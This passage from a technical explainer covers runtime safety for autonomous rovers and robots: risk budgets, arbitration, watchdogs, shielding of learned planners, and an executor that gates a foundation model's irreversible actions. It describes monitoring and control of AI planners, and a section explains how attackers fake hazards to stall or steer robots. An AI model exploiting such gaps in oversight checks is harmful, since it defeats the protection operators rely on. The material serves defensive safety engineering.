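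The penalty grows quickly with n. With γ at 0.995, it is about 1,500 for n = 400 and about 10²⁴ for n = 10,000. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding a reward of 1 to a number as large as 10²⁴ leaves it unchanged. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run, which was 400 in most scenarios.

The paper's full proof covers systems in which each action has exactly one outcome. The paper only sketches an extension to actions with random outcomes, which needs an even larger penalty. In both versions, a policy is safe only if its accident probability is exactly zero. For a rover that can always suffer a random fault, the method would therefore report that no safe policy exists.

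Miller and colleagues trained neural networks to do the switching and tested them on simulated cars and aircraft. The networks avoided every accident in the test scenarios, including some with starting positions not used in training. The networks also used the primary controller much more than the lookahead monitors did, often by over 50 per cent. But the proof applies to the exact best policy, and a trained network only approximates it. Miller and colleagues selected networks that had been safe in evaluation runs, so the evidence that any particular network is safe comes from testing.

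### A limit for each decision and a limit for the mission

Suppose a shield or a veto allows each decision a risk of 0.01, and the rover makes 100 decisions that use the whole allowance. If the risks are independent, the probability of losing the rover is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or 63 per cent. The chance of failure depends as much on the number of decisions as on the limit:

| Decisions | Chance of failure at 0.01 each | Chance of failure at 0.0001 each |
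|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |

Very low failure rates also add up over many hours of operation. Hobbs and colleagues cite the aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours has about a 1 per cent chance of such a failure.

If the risks aren't independent, the total can be lower. Suppose the only danger is a hidden crack in an axle, which is present with probability 0.01 and would break the axle on the first slope. The rover has a 1 per cent chance of failure however many slopes it crosses. The owners can't work out from a limit per decision alone whether they face a 1 per cent risk or a 63 per cent one.

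Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, set one limit for the whole mission. They look for the policy π with the highest expected reward, subject to

P^π(the spacecraft ever enters an unsafe state within H steps) ≤ δ

where H is the number of steps in the mission and δ the highest acceptable probability of failure. Their case is GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. The thrusters have a small leak, and every use may make it worse. A limit on a single manoeuvre would say little about whether the fuel will last.

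They first find the policy with the highest reward and then check its safety. But the formula they print for this check uses the safest action at every later step, even where the chosen policy would act differently. Suppose the chosen policy has a 0.03 probability of failure and the most cautious policy has 0.005. With the limit δ at 0.01, the printed formula would pass the chosen policy because the cautious one is safe enough. As with the earlier shelter-and-charger mistake, the remedy is to put the chosen policy's own actions into the formula. Even with that correction, the method may reject the highest-reward policy without finding a slightly less rewarding one that meets the limit.

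A mission limit gives the rover more freedom than a small limit on each decision. If the engineer divides a total risk of about 0.01 equally among 100 decisions, each decision can carry a risk of only 0.0001. That would rule out driving slowly across the dark line at a crevice risk of 0.004, even if the other 99 decisions carried no risk. With a limit of 0.01 for the whole mission, the rover can make two such crossings and have 0.002 left.

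However, a limit on the average risk over all possible missions can permit reckless behaviour in rare situations. Suppose the rover has a 0.005 probability of ending up on a slope where the fast way down saves a few minutes but destroys it half the time, while the slow way is harmless. Taking the fast way adds only 0.0025 to the mission's risk, so a policy could do it and still meet the limit of 0.01.

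The conflict resolver can prevent this by tracking how much more risk it can accept. It starts with 0.01, subtracts the total risk of each action it executes, and rejects any action whose risk exceeds what remains. It would reject the fast way down immediately. Because the risks along every possible drive add up to at most 0.01, the probability of losing the rover during the mission is also at most 0.01, whether or not the accidents are independent. The risk assigned to each action must include only what that action adds, because including the risk of later steps would count it twice. If an action makes a later accident unavoidable, the resolver must subtract the risk of that accident when the rover takes the action. Otherwise, staying between the shelter and the charger would again be assigned zero risk.

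The rover can also run out of its risk budget. If it uses all of it on two early shortcuts and then reaches a dark line that it cannot avoid, every way forward carries more risk than the budget still allows. The engineer therefore has to reserve enough for the least risky way of finishing the route, and calculating that reserve requires a model of the rest of the mission.

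## How the running system fails and how to repair it

When a system that passed every check on paper fails in operation, an engineer needs a log to find the cause. For every cycle, the log should record the sensor readings, the figures from each process and when it produced them, the resolver's choice, and where the rover was afterwards. The engineer can then replay the cycle in which things went wrong. If the readings were wrong, the rover needs better sensors. If the readings were right but the figures were wrong, a model needs correcting. If the figures were right and the resolver had a better action available, the arbitration rule is at fault. If the figures were right but none of the available actions was acceptable, the engineer has to add an action or change the goal.

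| Failure | Sign in the log | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Switching back and forth | Two actions alternate while the distance to the goal stays the same | Arbitration rule |
| Task that never finishes | Safety processes keep overriding the task, often in turn | Arbitration rule and task plan, sometimes the goal |
| Late recommendation | The state changed between the reading and the action | Schedule |
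| Hazard with no process | Strain or damage while every reported risk is low | A new model |
| Wrong transition probability | More slips or near misses than the model predicts | The existing model |
| Faulty shared sensor | All processes change their figures in the same cycle | Sensors |
| Crashed resolver | Missing cycle numbers | A separate watchdog |
| Feigned hazard | Halts that no second sensor confirms | Sensors and people |

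### Switching between two recommendations

Suppose the rover is driving to shelter and can pass a field of boulders on the north or the south side. The north route is longer, so the storm process recommends south. The south route runs closer to the crevice, so the crevice process recommends north. The resolver picks the route with the smaller total risk, but the totals are so close that small measurement errors decide the matter:

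| Minute | Total risk, north | Total risk, south | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0142 | North |
| 2 | 0.0145 | 0.0141 | South |
| 3 | 0.0144 | 0.0148 | North |
| 4 | 0.0151 | 0.0147 | South |

Turning towards the other route takes the whole minute, so the rover gets no closer to shelter. Every minute in the open adds 0.0003 to each route's storm risk, so after 20 minutes the totals have risen from about 0.014 to about 0.020. Because both totals rise by the same amount, the delay never makes the resolver settle on one route.

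A switching margin stops this. The resolver changes from its current action a to another action b only if

R(b) < R(a) − m

where m is the margin. With a margin of 0.0005, the rover goes north in the first minute. In the second minute, south is better by only 0.0004, so the rover keeps going. After a few minutes of driving, north is clearly the shorter way from where it now is.

With this margin, the rover may follow a route whose reported risk is up to 0.0005 above the lowest. That is less than the risk of wasting two minutes, but ten such choices could add 0.005 to a mission's risk, half of a 0.01 limit. The margin should therefore be only slightly larger than the measurement error.

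The engineer can instead set a minimum commitment time, during which the resolver may not change its choice. If the rover commits for k minutes, the extra risk is at most

(k − 1) · g

where g is the largest amount by which the risk of the current action can exceed that of the alternative in one minute. Suppose the rover has just committed to the north route for ten minutes when thick dust blows across it and adds 0.002 to the risk per minute. The remaining nine minutes add 0.018, more than the original risk of the whole drive. With a switching margin, the rover would have turned round in the next cycle.

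A margin is usually the better choice, but it needs risk figures. If the processes send only recommended actions, the engineer has to use a commitment time instead and let serious alarms interrupt it.

Switching can also occur without any measurement error. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) studies it in safety filters, which correct a controller's command only when it is unsafe. The controller drives the system toward the safety limit, the filter pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. These rapid changes can cause an accident because the filter's guarantee depends on a model that may be inaccurate for such abrupt commands.

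A small switching margin does not help at a crevice edge, where driving on really is much riskier than backing away. The paper's remedy is to make the filter predict more steps ahead, so it can respond before the limit is close. This takes more computation in every cycle.

### A task that never finishes

Even reasonable objections can stop a task if there are enough of them. Suppose each safety process objects to the task's action in one cycle out of five, independently of the others, and crossing a ridge takes five undisturbed cycles:

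| Safety processes | Chance of an undisturbed cycle | Chance of five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0014% |

With three processes, the rover will probably cross after some delay. With ten, only about one attempt in 70,000 succeeds, even though each process blocks attempts no more often than before.

*Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) simulates unmanned aircraft that can fail to reach the next phase of their mission either because a missile destroys them or because they keep making evasive manoeuvres and never follow their planned path. The aircraft earn reward for making progress, so one that dodges missiles forever earns none, even though it survives.

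A progress counter can detect the problem on the rover. If the distance to the goal has not fallen for, say, ten minutes, the resolver sends the task process a list of the places where safety processes flagged a hazard. The task process adds the expected delays to its map and plans again. Replanning takes computing time. The added delays should expire, because otherwise the rover may keep avoiding ground that has become safe since the dust settled.

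Some designers would rather let the resolver accept more risk the longer the rover is stuck. That gets the rover moving, but the ground is no safer. The accepted risk must at least stay within what remains of the mission's risk budget.

If the safety processes object to every route or veto every action, people may have to decide whether to accept more risk or give up the goal, and their answer can take a long time. In *An Approach to Model Interest for Planetary Rover through Dezert-Smarandache Theory* (2012), an unresolved conflict puts a rover into idle mode until instructions arrive. Such a conflict could arise when two instruments disagree about how interesting an area is, or when the navigation system advises against entering an interesting one. The paper proposes a method of combining conflicting evidence so that the rover can resolve these cases itself. Biesiadecki, describing how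 the Mars Exploration Rovers were driven, reports that they typically received commands at most once a day. At that rate, twenty unresolved conflicts could use up twenty days of a 90-day mission.

### Recommendations that arrive too late

A recommendation depends on sensor readings that are already old when the rover acts on it. Suppose the crevice process checks the ground every 2 seconds, and a check and the response to it take up to 0.5 seconds. If the edge comes into view just after a check has begun, the process does not notice it until the next one. The worst-case delay is

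D = P + w

where P is the time between the starts of two checks and w the longest time that a check and its response can take. Here the delay is 2.5 seconds, in which a rover moving at 8 centimetres per second travels 20 centimetres.

Each recommendation should have a deadline after which the resolver ignores it. If a rover is 60 centimetres from an edge and needs 20 to stop, it can safely travel 40 before braking. At 8 centimetres per second, a recommendation to continue must expire 5 seconds after the distance reading.

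The engineer also has to decide what happens when a process misses its deadline. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) describes two common substitutes for a missing command: repeating the last one or setting the command to zero. The scheduler can also stop the late computation, or let it finish and skip the next one. The right substitute depends on the hazard. For the rover, repeating the last command could mean driving over an edge, while a speed of zero could leave it in the open as a storm arrives.

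Requiring every computation to finish on time can be unrealistic on modern hardware, where running times vary a lot. Xu and colleagues therefore consider weaker requirements, such as at least m punctual results in any k consecutive attempts, or no more than a certain number of misses in a row. If the crevice process misses n checks in a row, its worst-case delay becomes

D = (n + 1) · P + w

With one missed deadline, the rover travels 36 centimetres in 4.5 seconds, which is within the available 40 centimetres. With two, it travels 52 centimetres in 6.5 seconds, which is too far. On open ground it could tolerate many more missed deadlines. Xu and colleagues point out that a missed deadline can matter far more during a critical manoeuvre than in steady operation.

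### How CIRCA separates planning from reacting

Planning is especially hard to fit into deadlines because search times can vary enormously. *CIRCA* (Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture), Musliner's 1993 University of Michigan thesis, describes an architecture in which the planner does not have to meet deadlines. In the main example, a simulated robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box and has to push a button soon after an emergency light comes on.

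The work is divided as follows:

1. The AI subsystem works out which states the arm could reach and chooses reactions that keep it out of the failure states. Each reaction is a test paired with an action, such as "if the light is on, push the button".
2. The scheduler tries to fit all the necessary reactions into a repeating schedule, using the longest time that each could take.
3. The real-time subsystem runs this schedule in a loop. It does nothing else, and even reading a message from the planner has its own place in the schedule.
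4. While the loop keeps the arm safe, the AI subsystem works on the next plan for as long as it needs.

A reaction prevents a failure only if its worst-case delay is shorter than the least time d in which the failure can occur:

P + w < d

In the example, d is 10 seconds for the emergency light. If checking the light, putting down a part and pushing the button took up to 4 seconds in total, the arm would have to check the light more often than once every 6 seconds.

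The planner can run slowly because the current plan keeps the arm within a set of safe states that neither external events nor the passage of time can make it leave. The new plan takes over only in a state that both plans can handle. On the rover, the stored risk tables and the conflict resolver belong in the real-time part and the search for a new route belongs with the planner, so a ten-minute search doesn't delay the response to a crevice.

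If the reactions don't all fit in the schedule, CIRCA can run the less important ones in spare time, without a guarantee. Running a 0.5-second check every second instead of every 2 seconds doubles its share of the processor's time, from a quarter to half, but shortens the worst-case delay only from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds. The schedule also reserves time for worst cases that rarely occur.

CIRCA needs a safe way to stall. The arm can put unfamiliar parts on a table until the planner has worked out how to pack them. A rover parked on firm ground in clear weather can wait too, but one in the open before a storm may have no safe state to wait in.

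Steps in a sequence also share one deadline. If the storm is 20 minutes away, folding the instruments, which takes up to 6 minutes, may leave only 14 for the drive to shelter. A model that restarts the clock after each step would wrongly allow all 20 minutes for the drive. Musliner describes a loop in which the arm stops for the emergency, starts moving again and stops again. Each time, it returns to the same modelled state with less time left before failure, but CIRCA has no record of how many times the loop has repeated. An engineer can add the elapsed time to the state, but this makes the model larger.

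Even a fast response can be wrong if the state changes between the reading and the action. Musliner gives the example of demolishing a building with sensors on its doors, where someone could walk in between the last check and the explosion. A ring of sensors several metres further out solves the problem, because if nobody has crossed the ring, nobody can reach the building for the next few seconds. The prototype could not check for such gaps, so the designer had to make sure each reading stayed valid until the action.

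### Where a robot should pause to think

A robot can sometimes save time by setting off before it has finished planning. This leaves more time for the search, but the robot may take a wrong step that it cannot undo. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*. They found the general problem intractable, although several approximate methods performed well on test problems. A rover could drive the first few metres that all its candidate routes share, and leave the irreversible choice until the plan is complete.

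If the robot does stop to plan, where it stops matters. Budd and colleagues tested this in 2026 in a simulated world where a robot absorbs radiation while moving and while planning. Their controller learned when to plan and when to move from 10,000 training problems, and they tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one run they describe, the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and did most of its planning there. It then made only one more planning step on a route of 80 steps.

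A method's excess cost is its cost above that of an optimal policy that needs no planning time. Lin's method, which considers only the benefit of the next planning step, had 2.4 times the excess cost of the new controller. A method that planned only at the start had 2.9 times as much. Preventing the new controller from adjusting the planner's settings made little difference here, so most of its advantage came from looking ahead to places where planning would add less cost.

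In another simulated world, an obstacle sometimes blocked the shorter route to the finish. The controller planned more when the obstacle was there, and did some of that planning after the robot had reached it. Lin's method had 37 per cent more excess cost than the controller, and the method that planned only at the start had 30 per cent more.

These results suggest that the rover should plan behind a boulder before it drives into the open. However, Budd and colleagues gave the planner an accurate model of the environment, which a rover on unfamiliar ground doesn't have. Their controller also can't send the robot on a detour to a good place to plan, so it can only use places already on the route.

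### A hazard that no process monitors

Suppose the rover has processes for crevices and storms but none for soft sand. It drives into the sand and its wheels start to sink, but every process still reports a low risk. No arbitration rule can help, because none of the risk figures measure this danger.

General checks on a rover's condition can catch some hazards that nobody modelled. According to Biesiadecki, the Mars Exploration Rovers checked their motor currents and tilt while driving. Sinking wheels may draw more current, so a current limit could stop the rover without identifying sand as the cause. But the wheels would already be in the sand by then, and the current doesn't indicate which way to drive out.

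False alarms are the other problem. Mars Daily describes fault limits for a rover's drilling that include an averaging period. Suppose the rover averages its last five current readings and stops if the average is more than 5 units above normal. A single reading 10 units above normal raises the average by only 2, so the rover keeps driving. If the current stays 10 units above normal, the average passes the limit at the third high reading. Averaging prevents some false alarms but also delays the response to real faults.

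CIRCA can plan reactions to unfamiliar cases. When a part of unknown shape arrives, the arm puts it on the table and the real-time subsystem notifies the planner. This works because the designer expected some shapes to be unfamiliar. An engineer must still examine the log and build a new safety process for a completely unexpected hazard.

The hazard that no safety process covers may be inside the rover. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* notes that theoretically perfect path planners sometimes fail because of how they interact with perception, mapping and goal planning. If the map updates too slowly, for example, adding a process for terrain would not fix the problem.

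### A wrong transition probability

A process can monitor the right hazard and still underestimate it. In front of the dark line, driving slowly had the smallest total risk, 0.014. That figure assumed that a slow rover would fall into a crevice with probability 0.04. If the true probability is p, the total risk of driving slowly is

0.1 · p + 0.010

The detour has a total risk of 0.018, so it becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.08. The estimate of p can be too low by a factor of two before the error changes the decision. The engineer can use this calculation to find which probabilities need the most careful measurement.

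Falls are too rare to reveal the model's error in time, but slips are more common. If the model predicts two slips in 100 metres and the rover slips nine times, the engineer should look for a cause, such as looser ground or worn wheels. Chance alone would produce that many slips less than once in a thousand such drives, provided the slips are independent.

A simple correction combines the old estimate with the new data. If the engineer gives the original estimate the weight of 100 metres of driving, the new slip rate is

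(2 + 9) / (100 + 100) = 0.055 per metre

The process then needs a new risk table, which takes little computation when the hazard has its own small model. Giving the old estimate more weight makes the rover less likely to overreact to bad luck, but also slows the correction. Using the highest plausible probability instead is safer for that hazard, but causes more detours and may lead the resolver to choose actions that are riskier in other ways.

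### One sensor that misleads every process

If three safety processes each miss a danger with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.000001. But if they all use the same position sensor, a wrong reading can make all three miss the danger together. If this happens with probability 0.001, the danger goes unnoticed at least a thousand times as often, so agreement between the processes makes the result look more reliable than it is.

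When the sensor fails suddenly, all the processes change their figures in the same cycle. A real storm can produce the same pattern, so the engineer needs to check the sensor against an independent source. For example, if the position sensor reports that the rover has jumped 3 metres while the wheels have barely turned, the sensor is probably wrong. A slow drift is harder to find because no single cycle looks unusual.

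The patent *Autonomous vehicle platform and safety architecture* (Brink, Hartung and colleagues, 2019) describes safety managers that monitor at least three components, each of which reports the same event independently. With two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement but can't always tell which sensor is wrong. With three distance readings of 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 metres, it can use the middle value, 2.1 metres. Using the average, about 3.0 metres, could let the rover drive too close to the edge.

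Extra sensors add weight and use power, and three identical cameras can all fail under the same layer of dust. Combining a camera with radar and wheel measurements gives better protection. Improving the conflict resolver can't replace this mix of sensors, because when identical cameras fail together, the resolver can receive figures that agree but are wrong.

Occasional errors are easier to handle. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* tested its planner in 5,000 simulated trials with observation error rates from 0.001 to 0.02. The planner executed no hazardous action, even at 0.02, which is nearly three times the rate of 0.0072 measured on the rover. But a stuck sensor can be wrong in every reading, an error rate far outside the range of those trials.

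### A resolver that crashes

If the conflict resolver crashes, the rover may keep executing its last command. The safety processes still produce correct recommendations, but nothing acts on them. The usual repair is a watchdog, a simple separate device that checks for a signal from the resolver in every cycle and takes over when the signal stops.

The resolver should send the heartbeat signal, with the cycle number, only after it completes a decision. If another part of the program sends it, the signal can continue while the decision loop hangs. Musliner and colleagues' 2003 mission planner shows a heartbeat signal only when it has no task. A watchdog would need a different signal for such a program, because silence may mean that the program is busy.

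Suppose a cycle lasts one second and overruns with probability 0.01. On a day with 300 minutes of driving, the rover runs 18,000 cycles. If the watchdog takes over after two missed signals in a row, it will take over by mistake about twice a day. If it waits for three, this happens about once in 55 days, but after a real crash a rover moving at 8 centimetres per second travels up to 24 centimetres before the watchdog responds. The calculation assumes that overruns are independent. If one difficult image can delay several cycles, false takeovers will be more frequent.

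Stopping is not always safe, so in every cycle the resolver should store a fallback action for the watchdog to use if the resolver fails. A second copy of the resolver helps against a hardware fault, but a software fault will crash both copies on the same input. After a restart, the system should check whether its current input caused the last crash and, if so, keep using the fallback.

### Feigned hazards

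An attacker can stop a system that puts safety first by faking a danger. For example, if a delivery robot stops whenever a person appears in front of it, someone could block it with a life-size cardboard figure on the pavement. The safety process works as designed, and the resolver correctly ranks the possible injury above the delivery.

Ignoring some of the alarms is a poor repair. Suppose that in 1,000 crossings the robot meets one person in its path and has one accidental false alarm, so half its alarms are real. If pranksters cause ten more false alarms, only one alarm in twelve is real, but a robot that ignored all twelve would still drive at that person. Limiting the number of stops would be worse, because an attacker could use them up before a person appeared.

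The robot should stop at once, then check the alarm with a different kind of sensor. A heat sensor, for example, might distinguish a cardboard figure from a person. If the second sensor detects nobody, the robot can back away and take another route, or ask an operator to look at the picture. Each false alarm still delays the robot, and an attacker who learns which sensors it uses can try to cause false readings in both.

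Verifying the sender protects the rover from a forged storm warning but not from a cardboard figure. In the log, the halts may cluster at one place or time, or may all come from the same sensor.

The repair for stalled tasks can create another weakness. If the task process adds delays to its map wherever a safety process raises an alarm, an attacker can stage hazards on some streets to steer the robot onto others. Operators should therefore review any route change that follows a series of unconfirmed alarms.

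If a real person stands in front of the robot, the hazard is real even if they mean to block it. The robot has to stay where it is or go around them, and leave it to other people to get them to move.

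## Using a learned planner for the main task

So far the task process has been a planner that solves an explicit model, and an engineer can check its action values before the rover sets out. A designer may prefer a learned planner, which could be a neural policy or a foundation model. A neural policy is a network that learns by trial and error to turn sensor readings into actions. A foundation model is a large general-purpose network that can write a plan from text and images. Either can respond to a situation for which nobody wrote a procedure, but engineers can't list in advance what it will propose.

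Proving a learned planner safe before deployment is rarely practical. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) report that one verification method took about 24 minutes to cover 25 time steps of a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Based on how the running time grew, they estimate that 200 steps would take more than 10³⁰ years. A proof would also hold only for the conditions it assumed. When they enlarged the obstacles in a steering task and added noise, a policy trained on the original task performed very poorly.

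Using a learned planner also makes it impossible to calculate each hazard's risk under the policy the rover will execute, because nobody knows what the planner will do in later states. The safety argument therefore has to hold for any action the planner proposes.

### Checking that the backup policy still works

Model predictive shielding (MPS) bases the argument on a backup policy. Each cycle has four steps:

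1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates that action for one step.
3. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
4. If the simulation reaches a safe resting state without an accident, the system executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

This is a form of runtime assurance, so the induction for safe sets also applies here, whatever the planner proposes. It requires an accurate model of the vehicle. It also requires a representation of the safe states, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out.

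The backup policy of Bastani and colleagues has two parts. A recovery policy brings the system close to a resting state, such as a stationary cart with its pole upright, and a simple linear controller keeps it there. The recovery policy is itself a neural network, but the shield simulates it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy fails more simulations, which restricts the planner more without making the system unsafe. When Bastani and colleagues removed the recovery policy, the system stayed safe but made no progress.

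### What the statistical version guarantees

If gusts or wheel slip affect the motion at random, one successful simulation proves little. Statistical MPS runs K simulations with different random disturbances and accepts the proposal only if all of them succeed. Suppose the recovery would really fail with probability ε or more. All K simulations then succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep this below a chosen value δ, the shield needs

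K = ⌈ log δ / log(1 − ε) ⌉

simulations, where the brackets mean rounding up. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with robust MPS, an earlier method that uses samples less efficiently:

| ε and δ | Simulations needed | Seconds per decision | Seconds with robust MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.15 | 11.88 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 | 56.92 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 | 1,958.37 |

(Their paper prints ε = δ = 0.95 for 59 simulations, but its own formula gives 59 at 0.05.)

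ε limits the chance that real disturbances defeat the recovery, and δ limits the chance that the simulations miss a risk larger than ε. δ is only the chance that a bad action passes, so a pass does not mean that the action is acceptable with probability 95 per cent. A planner that keeps proposing bad actions has many chances to get one through. If each of 20 proposals has a recovery that fails with probability 0.05, about one of them will pass.

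The guarantee in the table also applies to a single decision. Over 200 decisions, the allowances of 0.05 add up to 10, which says nothing about the whole run. Dividing an allowance of 0.05 equally among the 200 decisions would require about 33,000 simulations for each, or more than three minutes at the speed in the table. For runs of unlimited length, Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the allowances shrink at every step:

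εₜ = 6ε / (π² (t + 1)²)

These add up to ε, and δ shrinks in the same way. By the 200th decision, the shield would need about 18.5 million simulations. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant and accept a per-decision guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that disturbances have a known upper limit. The modified tests included Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The shielded policies on the cart and steering tasks nevertheless stayed safe in all 100 runs of each setting. In about half the runs of the original steering task, however, the vehicle stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle blocked it.

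### Planning the recovery with the task in view

A vehicle can get stuck like this because the backup policy moves it toward a resting state without regard to the goal. Steering around the obstacle might be just as safe, but the backup policy never does this.

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss as recovery regret:

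RR = E[ I(s) · ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π_b(s)) ) ]

I(s) is 1 in states where the shield takes over and 0 elsewhere. V\*(s) is the highest reward the system can earn from s, and Q\* is what it can earn if it takes the backup action once and then acts optimally. If the system would earn 90 by steering round a boulder but 84 by braking first, the regret in that state is 6. Like interference, regret measures one departure from the best plan at a time.

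Dynamic MPS keeps the test of whether a proposal is recoverable but changes what happens after a rejection. A local planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

Σᵢ γⁱ · R(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and the backup policy must still work from every state along the way. R is the reward for each step, γ the discount factor, and Q the learned policy's own estimate of what follows after n steps. The system executes the first action and searches again in the next cycle if necessary. If the search finds nothing, the ordinary backup takes over. An error in Q can send the vehicle the long way round, but it can't cause an accident, because Q plays no part in the safety test.

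Banerjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited search the regret is at most of order γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With γ at 0.9, looking ten steps ahead instead of five lowers this bound by about 40 per cent. But with ten options per step, it also raises the number of possible sequences from 100,000 to ten billion. Their search examined about 1,000 states and took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code.

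The planner also helps with training. The learned policy receives a large penalty whenever it triggers the shield, and it learns from the planner's successful detours. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a fixed environment and eight with moving obstacles. In the hardest ones, the goal lies inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small gap. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs:

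| Task | Shield uses per episode, dynamic MPS | Shield uses per episode, MPS | Return, dynamic MPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick walls, vehicle accelerates in any direction | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Thick walls, two-wheeled vehicle | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled vehicle | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Car on a hill, fixed environment | 0 | 0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

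Across the eight moving-obstacle tasks, the individual results average 21.3 shield uses for dynamic MPS and 90.4 for MPS. Banerjee and colleagues claim a 76 per cent reduction, which matches these averages but not the ones in their text, 24.7 and 124.1. They also report 29 per cent higher returns overall for dynamic MPS. The advantage is clear where obstacles block the direct route and disappears on several easier tasks. All these results assume a perfect model with no randomness.

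### What has followed since 2024

The timing of the switch can matter as much as the choice of recovery. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare MPS with gatekeeper. MPS checks whether the backup would work after one more step of the planner's policy. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the system could follow the planner and still switch safely. Suppose a robot in a corridor can't get back to the last doorway before a cart arrives, but can reach the next one. MPS rejects driving on because the backup fails after one step, while gatekeeper accepts it because the backup works after ten.

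In a simulated corridor, a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through. With MPS, the robot followed the planner on 55.3 per cent of steps but kept retreating to a side pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it followed the planner on 87.5 per cent of steps and reached the goal. Each result is an average of only five trials. Gatekeeper also has to simulate the planner several seconds ahead, which is easy for a small controller but could be very slow for a foundation model.

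Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, drop the assumption of a known model. They learn the vehicle's motion from data with a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. Their shield calculates a region that should contain the vehicle at each step of the recovery, instead of sampling. It accepts a proposal only if every region is safe and the last lies within a set where the backup can keep the vehicle indefinitely. The safety proof requires a well-calibrated model, and some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data.

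By the end of training, their method was safe on all ten tasks. On a simulated hopping robot, it earned the full survival reward of 1,000, as did MPS and dynamic MPS, but the shield intervened at every step. Because the learned policy never controlled the robot, this result doesn't show how well the policy and the shield work together.

A similar problem affects robot arms that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls it shield collapse. In one example, the model keeps reaching for an onion while the shield keeps pushing the gripper away from nearby hazardous bottles. The remedy is to retrain the model on the corrections, much as dynamic MPS does.

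A shield protects against the planner's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore lets a learned model rank candidate actions but keeps the shield outside the learned part of the system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses this separation for cases where the planner and its world model contain the same error. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), by contrast, predicts with a learned model and adds margins for the model's errors. After rejecting a plan, it uses the last backup that passed the check, because the backup computed for the rejected plan hasn't passed.

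### A foundation model repairs a lunar outpost

Some dangerous actions have no backup policy because the robot can't reverse them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, by Bingqi Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, deals with these. In one of its simulated missions, a module in a power unit has failed and the spare in storage doesn't work. The only good modules are in units that are switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, but a reply takes about five minutes and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

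A foundation model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, diagnoses the fault and proposes the steps. A separate program, the executor, decides whether the rover may carry them out. It records each fact as true, false or undecided and changes the record only after a measurement. The inventory list and the model's own claims never count as evidence. Huang and colleagues call its rule asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR):

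- The rover may take a reversible action if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- It may take an irreversible action only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

The rover can therefore look for a spare where the inventory lists it, since it loses only time if the shelf is empty. If the attempt fails, the rover has to check the uncertain facts before relying on them again. When the model proposes an irreversible action too early, the executor works out the quickest set of measurements that would settle the open questions. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, while asking Earth takes 308.5 seconds.

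Huang and colleagues prove three theorems. In the safety theorem, they show that the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. For this, they assume that the trusted starting facts are true, conclusive measurements are correct, actions change only what the model lists, and nothing changes between the last reading and the action. Musliner worried about a change in that interval in his demolition example.

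The cost theorem gives a minimum time that any policy waiting for the same evidence must spend establishing the missing facts. In the simulated rover runs, AKR spent exactly this minimum time at 17 of the 19 points where it ordered measurements before an irreversible action.

The completion theorem states that every run ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold, which requires a proof that the blocked action can never become permissible during the mission. The theorem needs much stronger assumptions. The planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists, such a plan must exist until the run ends, and actions and measurements must have some chance of succeeding. Nobody can prove that a foundation model meets the first assumption. A poor planner can also stop the mission needlessly. As written, the algorithm enters a hold when a request to Earth comes too late, even if the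 repair didn't require permission.

### How AKR compared with other rules

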